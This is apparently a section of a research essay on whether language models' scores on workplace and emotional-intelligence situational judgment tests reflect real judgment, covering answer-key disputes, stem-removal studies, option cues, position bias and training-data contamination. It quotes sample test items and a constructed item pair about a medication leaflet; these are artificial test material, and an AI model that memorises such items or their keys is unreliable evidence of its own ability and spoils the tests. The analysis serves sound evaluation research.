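The chatbots always recognized the worst option and usually agreed with the experts elsewhere, so a near-tie or a real disagreement seems more likely than ignorance. But this is a guess, and models trained on similar text can easily share a mistake. If the chatbots are right, the objection to majority keys also applies to expert keys, because a test-taker with better judgment than the panel loses points. Crediting the chatbots' answer would raise each of their totals by at most one point out of 24.

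### Whose experts?

Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score on their test means close agreement with Western experts. They suspect the models have a cultural bias, because their training text may come mostly from English-language or Western sources. A model could score well and still give poor advice in a workplace where, for example, people expect more deference to a supervisor.

Even "Western" may be too broad. Situation 4 is about the reliable colleague whose work has declined, reportedly because of personal problems. Among the German applicants, 59 percent chose the credited best answer. In Freudenstein and colleagues' trial of the English version, none of the 20 Americans did. If Americans chose that answer at the German rate, the probability that all 20 would avoid it is 0.41²⁰, or about one in 50 million.

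The two groups differed in more than nationality. The Americans were online workers paid a dollar to take part, while the applicants wanted a job. But on situation 1, 70 percent of the Americans and 64 percent of the applicants chose the answer credited as best, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The translators were neither professionals nor native speakers of English, and although native speakers reviewed their work, the translation of situation 4 may have changed its meaning. It's also plausible that Germans and Americans differ about how far colleagues should get involved in one another's private troubles.

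The chatbots also had trouble with situations 1 and 4, which concern personal problems at work. Apart from situation 9, these were the situations where they fell furthest behind the applicants in picking the worst options. They matched the key in 28 and 26 percent of runs, compared with 69 and 59 percent of applicants. The models may have learned a different norm about privacy from English text, or post-training may have made them more cautious about personal matters, but two situations are too few to tell.

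### Removing the situation

Even with a perfect key, we wouldn't know how people arrive at the credited answers. Krumm and colleagues investigated this by deleting the stems, which describe the situations. If people need to judge the situation, they should do badly when they can see only the options.

In the first of three studies, 436 people (257 students and 179 working people) took the Teamwork-KSA Test, a commercial SJT with 35 items and four options per item. The researchers randomly gave each person either the complete test or a version without stems. People averaged 20.64 correct answers with the stems and 17.67 without them. Random picking would average 35/4 = 8.75, so people without stems scored 8.92 points above chance, which is 75 percent of the 11.89-point margin for people with stems.

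Krumm and colleagues also compared the groups item by item. The stem made no statistically significant difference on 46 percent of the items, or on 71 percent after a correction for running 35 tests. The lower figure is the better guide. The correction sets a stricter standard for calling a difference real, which suits a researcher trying to show that stems matter, but it also inflates the share of items on which the stem seems to make no difference. Even 46 percent may be too high, since a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the stem had no effect.

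The three-point drop in total scores is also larger than it looks from these percentages. It is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. So people could earn most of their above-chance points without reading the situations, but reading them still helped a good deal.

The pattern was similar for students and working people, and for "should do" and "would do" instructions. Longer stems didn't matter more than short ones, but the specificity of the options did seem to matter. Two teamwork experts, who did not know the results, judged that the ten items with the clearest drops had options describing particular courses of action, such as how to involve the team in urgently preparing training material.

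The second study tested 552 pilots on ten items from each of three tests, which covered flying decisions, teamwork and integrity. The flying items ought to be hard to answer without the stem. In one, an aircraft's alternator fails at night with 15 to 30 minutes of battery power left, and the pilot must choose where to land. The stem made no significant difference on 43 percent of the 30 items, or 63 percent after correction. The pilots averaged 19.68 correct answers with stems and 16.52 without them. Assuming one option in four earns credit on every item, they kept 74 percent of their above-chance score without stems, almost the same as in the first study.

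The stem made a difference on seven of the ten flying items before correction, compared with five on each of the other tests. But the pilots did better without it on three of those seven. They also did clearly better without it on two of the teamwork items, so a stem can apparently mislead people as well as inform them.

In the third study, 40 people thought aloud while they answered teamwork items without stems. In about 40 percent of their explanations, they considered whether an option would generally be effective for teamwork. They chose the credited answer 63 percent of the time when they did this and 42 percent when they didn't. They compared the options with one another about as often, but this helped less. They were correct 54 percent of the time when they compared options and 48 percent when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

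These people had no stems to read, so they had little choice but to use general rules. Their explanations show that such rules are enough for many items, but leave open how much people rely on them when they can also read the situation. Krumm and colleagues did not record anyone thinking aloud with the stems in place.

### Knowing what generally works

These results are central to Lievens and Motowidlo's case that SJTs mostly measure general domain knowledge. In their theory, people who know how to act at work have two kinds of knowledge. They learn job-specific knowledge by doing the job or one like it. They acquire general domain knowledge earlier, from sources such as parents and school. It consists largely of beliefs about whether it helps to be agreeable, conscientious and so on.

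Lievens and Motowidlo call such a belief an implicit trait policy, and researchers can measure it without asking about it directly. Suppose psychologists rate the agreeableness of four response options as 1, 2, 4 and 5. One test-taker rates the effectiveness of the same options as 2, 3, 4 and 5. Her ratings correlate .99 with the options' agreeableness, so she has a strong policy that agreeable behavior is effective. Another test-taker rates them 4, 3, 3 and 4. His correlation is 0, so agreeableness has no consistent influence on his judgments. If the experts who set the answer key mostly favor agreeable options, the first test-taker will earn a high score even if she knows nothing about the particular job.

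This can still be useful knowledge. Lievens and Motowidlo describe a study that separated an SJT's scores into a general part and a job-specific part, which predicted job performance about equally well. In another study, medical students' scores on an SJT about helping others correlated .22 with their clinical performance in primary care, .31 with their self-rated agreeableness, and only .04 with verbal reasoning. Lievens and Motowidlo argue that agreeable people are more likely to believe that agreeable behavior works, and that in jobs where it does work, this belief counts as knowledge.

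The theory fits some tests better than others. Freudenstein and two colleagues later tried to measure implicit trait policies with nine SJT-TW items and 339 working adults. Experts identified seven options that expressed high or low agreeableness and 12 that expressed high or low conscientiousness. But policies for the two traits didn't form separate factors, and the researchers concluded that the items were unsuitable for measuring them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Underlying Psychological Processes of Situational Judgment Tests* (2020), Freudenstein argues that his results challenge the whole idea that SJTs measure implicit trait policies. General knowledge of what works may still explain much of an SJT-TW score, but that knowledge probably isn't a neat set of beliefs about personality traits.

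### Can people reconstruct the situation?

Some psychologists replied that removing the stem doesn't fully remove the situation. Melchers and Kleinmann (2016) argue in *Why Situational Judgment Is a Missing Component in the Theory of SJTs* that a theory of these tests should not neglect situational judgment. Others noted that the options contain clues to the situation. In one SJT-TW option, the test-taker thanks a colleague for the feedback but politely declines the offer. A reader can infer that the colleague has commented on something and offered help.

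Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues (2020), in *Is it all in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this idea by measuring situation construal, a person's own impression of a situation. One person may see a meeting as a threat, while another sees it as a routine task. In their first study, 227 people answered 23 SJT items and rated each situation on eight characteristics, such as whether there was work to do and whether someone was facing criticism. The ratings helped predict people's answers, even after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to see all situations in the same way. But people rated each situation after answering the item, so their answers may have influenced their impressions.

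To address part of this problem, the researchers divided the second study's 727 participants into three groups, who rated the situations after seeing the complete item, only the options, or only the stem. On eight of the nine items in the final analysis, impressions predicted answers about as well in the options-only group as in the complete-item group. People apparently do picture a situation, but they can do so from the options alone.

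Two experts rated which impressions should help someone find the right answers to the work-related items. People who could read the stem formed impressions slightly closer to the experts' than people who saw only the options (mean correlations of .62 and .56). But in both groups, people whose impressions were closer to the experts' were only slightly more likely to choose the credited answer (average correlations of about .1).

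The third study is the weakest. Among 125 people rated by colleagues, friends or family, impressions of the situations predicted at least one peer rating on 14 of 18 items, beyond what the SJT answers predicted. With 18 items, eight characteristics and four peer ratings, there were 576 tests. About 29 would be significant by chance, and about 50 were. Adding the impressions explained a further 6 to 10 percent of the variance on average, but eight columns of random numbers would explain about 6 percent in a sample that small. There may be a real effect, but it's probably much smaller than the reported figures.

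In *Putting Judging Situations Into Situational Judgment Tests*, Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues (2015) used an SJT about dealing with people from other cultures. They asked test-takers what the people in the scene were thinking and feeling, as well as how to respond. According to Lievens and Motowidlo, adding the answers about the scene predicted performance in international work better than the judgments of responses alone. So reading a situation well seems to be a useful skill that standard SJTs largely don't measure.

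The written stems in Krumm and colleagues' study may have given too little detail to make a situation vivid. In *Removing situation descriptions from situational judgment test items*, Schäpers, Lievens and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the stem-removal experiment with a leadership SJT, giving 279 people video stems, written stems or no stems. Removing either kind of stem lowered scores by the same amount, about 0.53 standard deviations, so the situation mattered no more when it was shown on video.

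In *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity of construct-driven situational judgment* (2020), Schäpers, Freudenstein and colleagues had 158 people answer an SJT about their own personalities, with stems for half the items and none for the other half. The stem made no significant difference on 86 to 96 percent of items. Scores correlated .45 with a personality questionnaire when people saw the stems and .46 when they didn't. This result is less relevant to competence, because the test has no right answers and a person shown only "What would you do?" and four options can still describe herself.

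In *The role of situations in situational judgment tests* (2019), Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues compared three work-related SJTs with and without stems to see whether stems help predict how people do at work. The two versions predicted general job performance about equally well, but differed in how well they predicted more specific outcomes, such as how well people adapt to others.

Most of this later work came from a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). The project's final report, *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, concludes that answers to SJTs are "not very 'situational'" and probably depend mostly on the options.

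### What this means for a model's score

If an SJT measures general knowledge of what works, a language model is in a good position to earn a high score legitimately. People learn this knowledge from parents, teachers and colleagues, but they also write much of it down in management books, advice columns and novels. The knowledge is no less real when a model learns it from text instead of from experience. A high score can then be valid evidence that the model knows which kinds of behavior usually work, at least according to the experts who set the key, provided the score didn't come from option cueing or contamination.

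The same score is much weaker evidence that a model can interpret a particular situation. In Krumm and colleagues' first study, people who answered without seeing the stems averaged 17.67, with a standard deviation of 3.36. If their scores were normally distributed, about one in five would beat the 20.64 averaged by people who saw the stems. A test-taker with better-than-average general knowledge can therefore outscore the typical person without reading any of the situations. The chatbots' lead over people on the SJT-TW could come entirely from such knowledge, although nobody has reported how people do on that test without stems.

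Situation 9, where the chatbots disagreed with the experts most consistently, also fits this account. The only information in its stem is that the team is setting objectives for an upcoming task, so there is little to misread. The disagreement was probably over which objectives work best in general.

The GECo provides better evidence that models read the situation. On its test of managing other people's emotions, the six models that Schlegel and colleagues tested averaged 75 percent, while a model that always chose the same conflict style would score 20 percent. Unless the wording of the options gave the answers away, the models must have told the situations apart. Researchers could check this by giving models the options without the stems. They could also keep an item's options and change one fact in the stem so that a different option becomes the best. A model relying only on general rules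 would choose the same option both times.

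## Cues in the response options

A test-taker can sometimes identify the credited answer from the wording of the options alone, for example because it is the only polite one or is much longer than the others. This is called option cueing, and it lets the test-taker answer correctly without using the judgment the test should require.

Current language models beat chance by a wide margin on school and college exam questions when they see only the answer options. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with an SJT, so it's uncertain how much of the models' SJT scores comes from cues in the options. However, their scores on one test of managing emotions rule out the crudest explanations based on cues.

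### Telling a cue from knowledge

In the Surbhi item, one option for the lonely newcomer is to "make an effort to talk to people and be friendly himself". Someone might pick it because she believes that newcomers who approach their colleagues usually make friends, which is general domain knowledge and may be much of what an SJT legitimately measures. Someone else might pick the same option because "friendly" sounds like a word that test writers reward.

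Rewording the option would help tell the two test-takers apart. Suppose it became "start conversations with the people at the next desks". The action is nearly the same but the pleasant word is gone, so the first test-taker should still choose it and the second might not. The method is limited because it's hard to describe a kind action in neutral words.

Five kinds of cue could matter in an SJT:

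- One option has a more desirable tone than the others.
- The credited option is longer, perhaps because its writer added details to make it defensible.
- The credited option contains hedges such as "usually", while the others contain words such as "always".
- One moderate option sits among extreme ones.
- The credited answer appears more often in some positions than in others.

None of these cues is always reliable. In a sample item from the GECo, a boss complains that the test-taker neglected other projects. One maladaptive thought is that the boss is "always unfair", but one adaptive thought is that bosses are "never fully satisfied", so avoiding absolute words would not separate the two.

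Most of the human evidence concerns tone. *A closer look at response options* (Kaminski, Felfe and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how desirable the options seemed. People took an SJT normally, without situation descriptions, or under instructions to make a good impression. Desirability was related to their answers in all three formats. Together, desirability and plausibility explained about a third of the reliable variance (the variance that isn't random error), which would be about 20 percent of the total variance on a test with a reliability of .60.

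Effective actions are often socially desirable, so someone who knows what works will tend to pick desirable options too. The result therefore doesn't show that people were exploiting a flaw. It also isn't evidence of whether length or hedging affects SJT answers.

Some social tests for models contain much more obvious cues. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examines benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In one set of two-option factual questions, whenever one option contained the phrase "does not provide", the other was correct, so a program could answer those questions without reading the story.

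### Answering without the question

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the options in academic tests reveal about the correct answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. It got 39 percent right on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, and 83 percent on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. Guessing at random would get 25 percent and 50 percent.

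An earlier version of TruthfulQA had four options, and people found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The revision removed that cue but evidently left others. Chandak and colleagues' model had the advantage of training on the format, and a model that sees both the question and the options doesn't necessarily use the same shortcuts.

Options written by language models may make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU to ten options per question, with additional wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model scored 41 percent on it, where chance is 10 percent, so it earned about 34 percent of the available points above chance, compared with 19 percent on the original MMLU.

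The same thing could happen with SJTs written by models. When Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of the STEM, people got 93 percent right, compared with 69 percent on the original short form. Wrong options that were easy to spot would explain the higher score, but so would simpler situations. ChatGPT's version of the GEMOK-Blends was harder than the original, with people getting 47 percent right instead of 68 percent, so the items it writes are not always easy to guess.

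Models can also answer from the options alone without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur and two colleagues found that four openly available models beat chance this way, and suggested that the models might be inferring the missing question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models on three academic tests, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56 percent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options.

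Letting models reason before answering helped less often when the question was missing. It significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw everything, and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the options.

To find out how the models did it, the researchers classified 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question must be. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83 percent of the time when the model's final answer was correct and 9 percent of the time when it was wrong. Models were more likely to answer incorrectly when they relied on shallow cues.

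In one question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only those options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle, so its earlier correct answer had clearly come from the cue.

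Reasoning traces may not faithfully describe how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several standard checks. They still show why a model's success is ambiguous when it hasn't seen the question. The model might be using a shallow cue, applying real knowledge, reconstructing the question, or remembering it from training, and a score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

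Even a successful reconstruction of a question from its answer choices is hard to interpret. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 14 models the answer choices from medical questions and asked them to write the missing questions. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. They may have recognized questions they had seen before or inferred them from distinctive choices. Neither possibility explains most of the models' accuracy, because it held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

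SJTs leave even more room for test takers to use general knowledge. Krumm and colleagues found that people keep about three quarters of their above-chance points when the stems are removed. If a current model did as well as people without the stems, it might only be applying the same general rules they do. To check whether it also relies on cues in the wording, researchers would have to rewrite the options so that they describe the same actions but are more alike in tone and length. A large drop in the model's score would suggest that it had been relying on those cues.

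The closest recent evidence on social questions is less direct. For *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions that were meant to defeat simple shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87 to 88 percent on an older theory-of-mind test but less than 61 percent on the new questions. Human experts got nearly 90 percent on the new questions.

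Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts, including reasoning from the options instead of the story. That is plausible, but the models may also have scored lower because the new questions require harder inferences. The experts' high score shows that the questions are answerable, but it doesn't establish that the models' earlier success was due to cues.

### Moving the options around

Position is an easy cue to study because researchers can reorder the options without changing their wording. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) summarizes early experiments in which reordering the options produced performance gaps of about 13 to 85 percent.

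The effect of answer position is much smaller in recent large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer first in every MMLU question, then second, third and fourth. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between the best and worst positions. DeepSeek-V4's differed by 8.1 points, or 1.5 when the prompt told it to think step by step. The accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B differed by as much as 56.9 points when the prompt included worked examples.

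English results don't always apply to other languages. Even with step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. Li and colleagues found almost no position effect in models that reason at length before answering.

A model's total score can also stay about the same when the options are reordered, even if its individual answers change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a law-school admission test didn't significantly change any model's accuracy. But the frontier models switched between correct and incorrect answers on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the questions, and small models did so on 25 to 30 percent. Gains and losses roughly canceled out, which suggests random variation rather than a preference for one position. A researcher interpreting a model's answer to a single SJT item should therefore test the item with its options in several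 orders.

Some of the models that took the emotional intelligence tests may have favored answers in certain positions. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the six models Schlegel and colleagues tested, tended to choose the first option on both four-option and five-option questions. This preference raises a score only if the first option is correct unusually often, and it lowers the score if correct answers are evenly spread. It is therefore an unlikely explanation for high scores on all five tests.

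### Two GECo subtests

A simple rule for choosing among the options could work better on one of the two parts of the GECo than on the other. On the Regulation subtest, which concerns one's own emotions, each of the 28 items offers two adaptive and two maladaptive thoughts, and people pick two.

In the item about the dissatisfied boss, the adaptive thoughts appear to be accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering a client's praise. The other two thoughts are that one should have been better organized and that the boss is always unfair. A reader who had not seen the situation could probably sort most of these by tone. If the adaptive thoughts always sounded calmer, choosing the two calmest would earn a perfect score without reading the situation.

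On the Management subtest, which concerns other people's emotions, a model that always chooses the same conflict style scores no better than chance. This also makes an option's moderation a weaker cue to the correct answer. For example, listening to the crying colleague for a while, at the risk of being late for the meeting, is a compromise between canceling the meeting and putting him off, but a model that always chose such compromises would score only 0.2.

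The raw scores on the two tests are hard to compare because their chance scores are so different. Subtracting the chance score and dividing by the points available above chance puts them on a common scale. For the models' Regulation score, this gives (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

| | Regulation | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Random picking | .50 | .20 |
| Best possible score from one fixed rule | 1.00, if tone always separates the options | .20, if the rule is to use one style |
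| Six models, mean | .86 | .75 |
| People in original study, mean | .56 | .45 |
| People in Schlegel and colleagues' own samples, mean | .54 | .54 |
| Models' share of above-chance points | 72% | 69% |
| People's share, original study | 12% | 31% |
| People's share, Schlegel and colleagues' own samples | 8% | 43% |

The models do about equally well on both tests after adjusting for chance. If they had mainly picked pleasant thoughts, they should have done much worse on Management, where no single style works. Their Management score is therefore the better evidence that they adapt their answers to the situation.

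The Regulation score doesn't show that the models used tone. About 48 of the 56 thoughts they picked were adaptive, and about eight were maladaptive. Tone may sometimes be misleading. For example, the thought that one should have been better organized is a form of self-blame, but it can sound like a responsible plan for improvement.

People's low Regulation scores are also weak evidence that the cues are hard to notice, because some people probably recognized the adaptive thoughts but answered honestly.

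Across the six models, scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (about .04). DeepSeek V3, for example, had the highest Management score, .85, but the second-lowest Regulation score, .82. The tests may require different abilities, but six models are far too few to establish that.

The Management result still has other possible explanations. The item writers may have worded the credited option more carefully in each item, whichever style it represented, or the models may have seen the items before. The models may also be able to reconstruct the situation from the options, as people can. For example, a reader can tell from the five responses to the crying colleague that he is sad, that someone else will take over his projects and that a meeting is about to interfere. In that case, a good score without the stems would show that the models didn't need them, but it wouldn't show that the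 models had poor judgment.

### The pull toward friendly answers

A model might also have a general preference for friendly options, which would raise its scores on some tests and lower them on others. In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in 13 models. They built 500 four-option questions from requests for advice on Reddit and based the credited answers on the five most endorsed replies. The best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 55 percent.

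The researchers then examined 50 wrong answers from each model. For most models, the most common problem was what they call superficial friendliness. For example, when another person had caused harm, the models recommended tolerance no matter how serious the harm was.

Xu and colleagues suspect that post-training made the models more agreeable but less attentive to the situation. Their personality experiment offers some support, since models did better when told to have a disagreeable personality than an agreeable one. But Reddit users may endorse firmer responses than professional mediators would, so some of the friendly answers may have been better than the key suggests. The models tested are also all obsolete now.

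Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALEVAL*, found a similar preference in a different format. They hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories, in which a model plays the main character and chooses what to say next. Each choice leads to another scene, until the character either achieves their goal or fails.

In the Chinese version, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 54 percent of the goals in stories about cooperation and helping, 32 percent in stories about competition, and 28 percent in stories about manipulation or conflict. The human averages, from only 20 graduate students, were 65, 55 and 51 percent. When models and people chose differently at the same point, the models more often chose positive behavior even when it led to failure.

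A model can fail this test without having poor judgment. Some stories reward the player for harming someone else, and a model that refuses may still be able to identify which line would work. Failures in competitive stories are more relevant to SJTs, because competing for something is often legitimate.

A preference for friendly responses can't fully explain the GECo Management scores. Competing and avoidance, probably the least friendly of the five styles, are correct in eight of the 20 items, so a model that never chose either could score at most 60 percent. All six models averaged more than that, from 67 to 85 percent, so each must have sometimes chosen one of these styles when it was correct. DeepSeek V3's 85 percent equals 17 correct answers, which means it correctly chose competing or avoidance in at least five of the eight items, on average.

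### Same options, different situation

Changing one fact in the stem while keeping the same options tests more directly whether models use the situation. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general idea with a man who loses a shirt. Whether he is upset depends on what the shirt meant to him, so a rule that losing things makes people sad won't always give the right answer.

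An SJT pair might begin like this:

*Your colleague Dana has written a leaflet for patients, which goes to the printer in ten minutes. You notice that she has used a shade of blue that you find dull. Dana is happy with the leaflet and wants to print it as it is.*

In the second version, only the middle sentence changes:

*You notice that she has given the maximum daily dose as 40 mg instead of 4 mg.*

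Both versions have the same options:

- (a) Let the leaflet go to the printer as Dana wrote it.
- (b) Tell Dana that the leaflet can't go until she changes it.
- (c) Suggest that Dana raise the matter at next week's team meeting.
- (d) Agree to print it if Dana consults you about the next one.

In the first version, (a) is the best answer, because the color is a matter of taste and Dana cares about it more. In the second, (b) is best, because patients could take ten times the safe dose. A test-taker who always picks the friendliest option, the firmest option or the compromise gives the same answer both times and gets at most one right.

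The scorer should give credit only when a test-taker answers both versions correctly. Suppose a model ignores the stem and chooses (a) with probability p and (b) with probability q. If it takes the two versions in separate conversations, its chance of getting both right is p × q. Since p + q can't exceed 1, this chance can't exceed 1/4, even if the model guesses which two options earn credit. A model that picked randomly among all four options would get both right one time in 16. A model that got both right in 18 out of 20 pairs would almost certainly be using the stems.

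The model might still be using the details in the stem in a simple way. A wrong dose on a leaflet is an obvious emergency, and a model could learn to choose the firm option whenever a stem mentions medicine. A good set would include pairs where the medical detail is trivial and the design detail is serious, such as a color that makes a warning unreadable. It would also vary subtler details, such as who has authority over the leaflet or whether Dana already knows about the mistake.

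Experts should answer both versions before anyone tests a model. If they disagree on either version, a model's wrong answer may reflect a debatable key instead of a failure to read the situation. Giving the pairs to people would also be useful, since Krumm and colleagues' results suggest that people don't always use the stem much either.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Another way to avoid these cues is to omit the response options. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model responds to a question in its own words and a second model checks whether the response matches a reference answer in meaning. On two difficult academic tests, recent models used as the checker agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

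Scores usually fall when models have to answer without seeing the choices. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points across the models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical experiment, mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a smaller gap on questions about the news, from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 21 for GPT-4o mini.

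These drops don't measure option cueing directly, because options also show the test-taker how specific an answer should be and give them a chance to notice a mistake. Many questions are unclear without options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because these were not specific enough or had several correct answers.

The need for a single correct answer is a serious problem for SJTs. If a model is asked what Surbhi should do about his unfriendly colleagues, it might suggest inviting one of them to lunch, which is close enough to the credited option to count as correct. It might instead suggest asking his manager for a task he could share with someone. That could be equally good advice, but answer matching would probably mark it wrong because it doesn't match any of the four options.

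Experts would have to rate open-ended answers for effectiveness, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Open-response SJTs for people already exist, and *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills* (2025) explores how language models could help assess the answers. But raters may prefer long, polished or warm replies, so the same cues that help a test-taker choose an option could also inflate the ratings of written answers.

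Chen and colleagues directly tested whether models choose what they would have written. At points in the stories where the main character speaks, they had five models write the next line without seeing the options. Annotators judged that the model's line resembled one of the options 67 percent of the time in Chinese and 60 percent in English. In those cases, the model had chosen the similar option about 80 percent of the time.

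The researchers conclude that multiple-choice questions can effectively reflect what models generate, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the chosen line resembled the model's own in only 54 percent of cases in Chinese and 48 percent in English. When it didn't, the usual reason was that none of the available lines was similar. The 80 percent agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the stories offered an average of only 2.17 lines at each point, so random choice would often have picked the similar one.

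The chosen and written lines matched in roughly 60 percent of cases for three larger models, GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 40 percent for two small models. Newer models might match more often, and adding better options to the stories would probably also help.

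## Prior exposure to items and scoring rules

Developers train language models on much of the public web, and some chatbots can search it while they answer. A model may therefore have seen a test's items, answer key or scoring rules before it answers. Researchers call this contamination.

Nobody seems to have measured how much contamination raises models' SJT scores. Contamination is unlikely to explain the teamwork scores, because the answer key wasn't public. It could have raised the emotional intelligence scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of them.

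### What a model may have seen

Exposure to an item's wording alone probably does little to a model's score. If the training data included the Surbhi item and its four options but didn't show which one earns credit, the model would still have to choose. Unlike a person who saw the item early, it wouldn't think the item over or ask a friend between training and the test. However, a web page that reproduces test items may also discuss the answers.

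Exposure to the answer key is much more serious. A model that has learned which option the experts credited can pick it without judging the situation. Its score would still measure its agreement with the experts on those items, but would be no evidence that it could advise another newcomer in slightly different circumstances.

Knowing some scoring rules helps a test-taker more than knowing others. Knowing that the SJT-TW deducts a point for calling the worst option best doesn't help anyone find the worst option. On the GECo Management test, each conflict style is correct in four of the 20 items, so someone who knows this and has chosen collaboration ten times can tell that at least six of those answers are wrong. Someone who knows that GECo answers are marked right or wrong also has a reason to give the best response, even though the test asks what she would do. Her score could still reflect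 what she knows, but it would be weak evidence of how she behaves.

A model may also have read about the theory behind the scoring key, but this isn't contamination. If a model uses appraisal theory to work out that Alfonso feels relief when his unpleasant supervisor leaves, it is applying knowledge that the STEU is meant to test. A psychology student who had taken a course on emotion would have the same advantage. However, the score is weaker evidence that the model can tell what people feel in cases where the theory is wrong or makes no clear prediction.

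### Public items and a private key

The complete STEM and STEU items are in an online supplement to a 2008 article by MacCann and Roberts, and the GEMOK-Blends items are in another journal's supplement. Schlegel and colleagues tested the models years after both supplements appeared, and their article doesn't discuss whether the models had trained on the items. The items were probably available for training, but only the developers could check whether they were used.

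Mittelstädt and colleagues chose the SJT-TW because its answer key wasn't public. The situations and options are available online in German and English, so the chatbots may have seen them. Copilot, Gemini and the you.com assistant could also search the web. The researchers write that the chatbots couldn't access the correct answers because the key was private. This is slightly too strong, since anyone who had obtained the key could have posted it. However, every chatbot missed the best answer to situation 9 in all ten runs, which is unlikely if any of them had the key.

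The emotional intelligence test scores also provide some indirect evidence. Copyright protects the GECo items, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only examples and summaries. If models had gained a lot from the public items, they should have done better on the three public tests than on the GECo. They earned 71 percent of the above-chance points on the STEM, 73 percent on the STEU and about 80 percent on the GEMOK-Blends, compared with 72 and 69 percent on the two GECo tests. Models did slightly better on the public tests at most, and the GEMOK-Blends may just be easier for them. The comparison is also limited because copyrighted items can end up in training data.

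Models also tend to miss the items that people miss. Across 105 of the emotional intelligence items, the proportion of people who answered correctly correlated .46 with the proportion of models that did. The correlation was also .46 on the SJT-TW, whose key is private. A model reproducing a memorized key would be no more likely to miss the items that people find hard, so this pattern makes it less likely that memory produced most of the scores, though some answers may still have been memorized.

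### Which questionnaires do models remember?

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models directly for exposure to psychological questionnaires. The five tasks were based on the Big Five Inventory and three questionnaires about values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. In all four questionnaires, people rate statements about themselves or their views and no answer is correct, so none is an SJT.

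| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a definition of the trait |
| Fill in a masked keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No clean baseline |
| Match an item to its trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20, guessing among five traits |
| Say how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, guessing on a five-point scale |
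| Choose the answer that earns a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, guessing on a five-point scale |

The average model shows no sign of having memorized the items' wording. Its attempts to reproduce the items were no closer to the originals (0.31) than a short definition of the relevant trait (0.32), so a model given only the trait an item concerns, such as extraversion, could do about as well.

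GPT-5 is an exception, at least on the Big Five Inventory. Its similarity was 0.67, and an automated grader gave its attempts an average of 5.7 out of 6 for closeness in meaning. It also filled in 84 percent of the masked keywords correctly. Dozens of adjectives would fit a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is ___", so it must have memorized many of the items. On the moral questionnaire, though, its similarity was only 0.31, against a baseline of 0.30, so exposure to one well-known test evidently doesn't imply exposure to all of them.

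Some of the recall figures are based on very few answers, because Han and colleagues left out refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the moral questionnaire, but it refused 93 of 96 requests.

The other three tasks are weaker evidence of memory. Anyone who understands the word "reserved" can match it to extraversion and work out that agreeing with it should lower the score. The target-score task names the trait and the desired score, so a model can succeed through understanding alone. Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but a model that had never seen the questionnaires might do nearly as well. Faking, in which models adjust their answers without being given a target, is a separate question.

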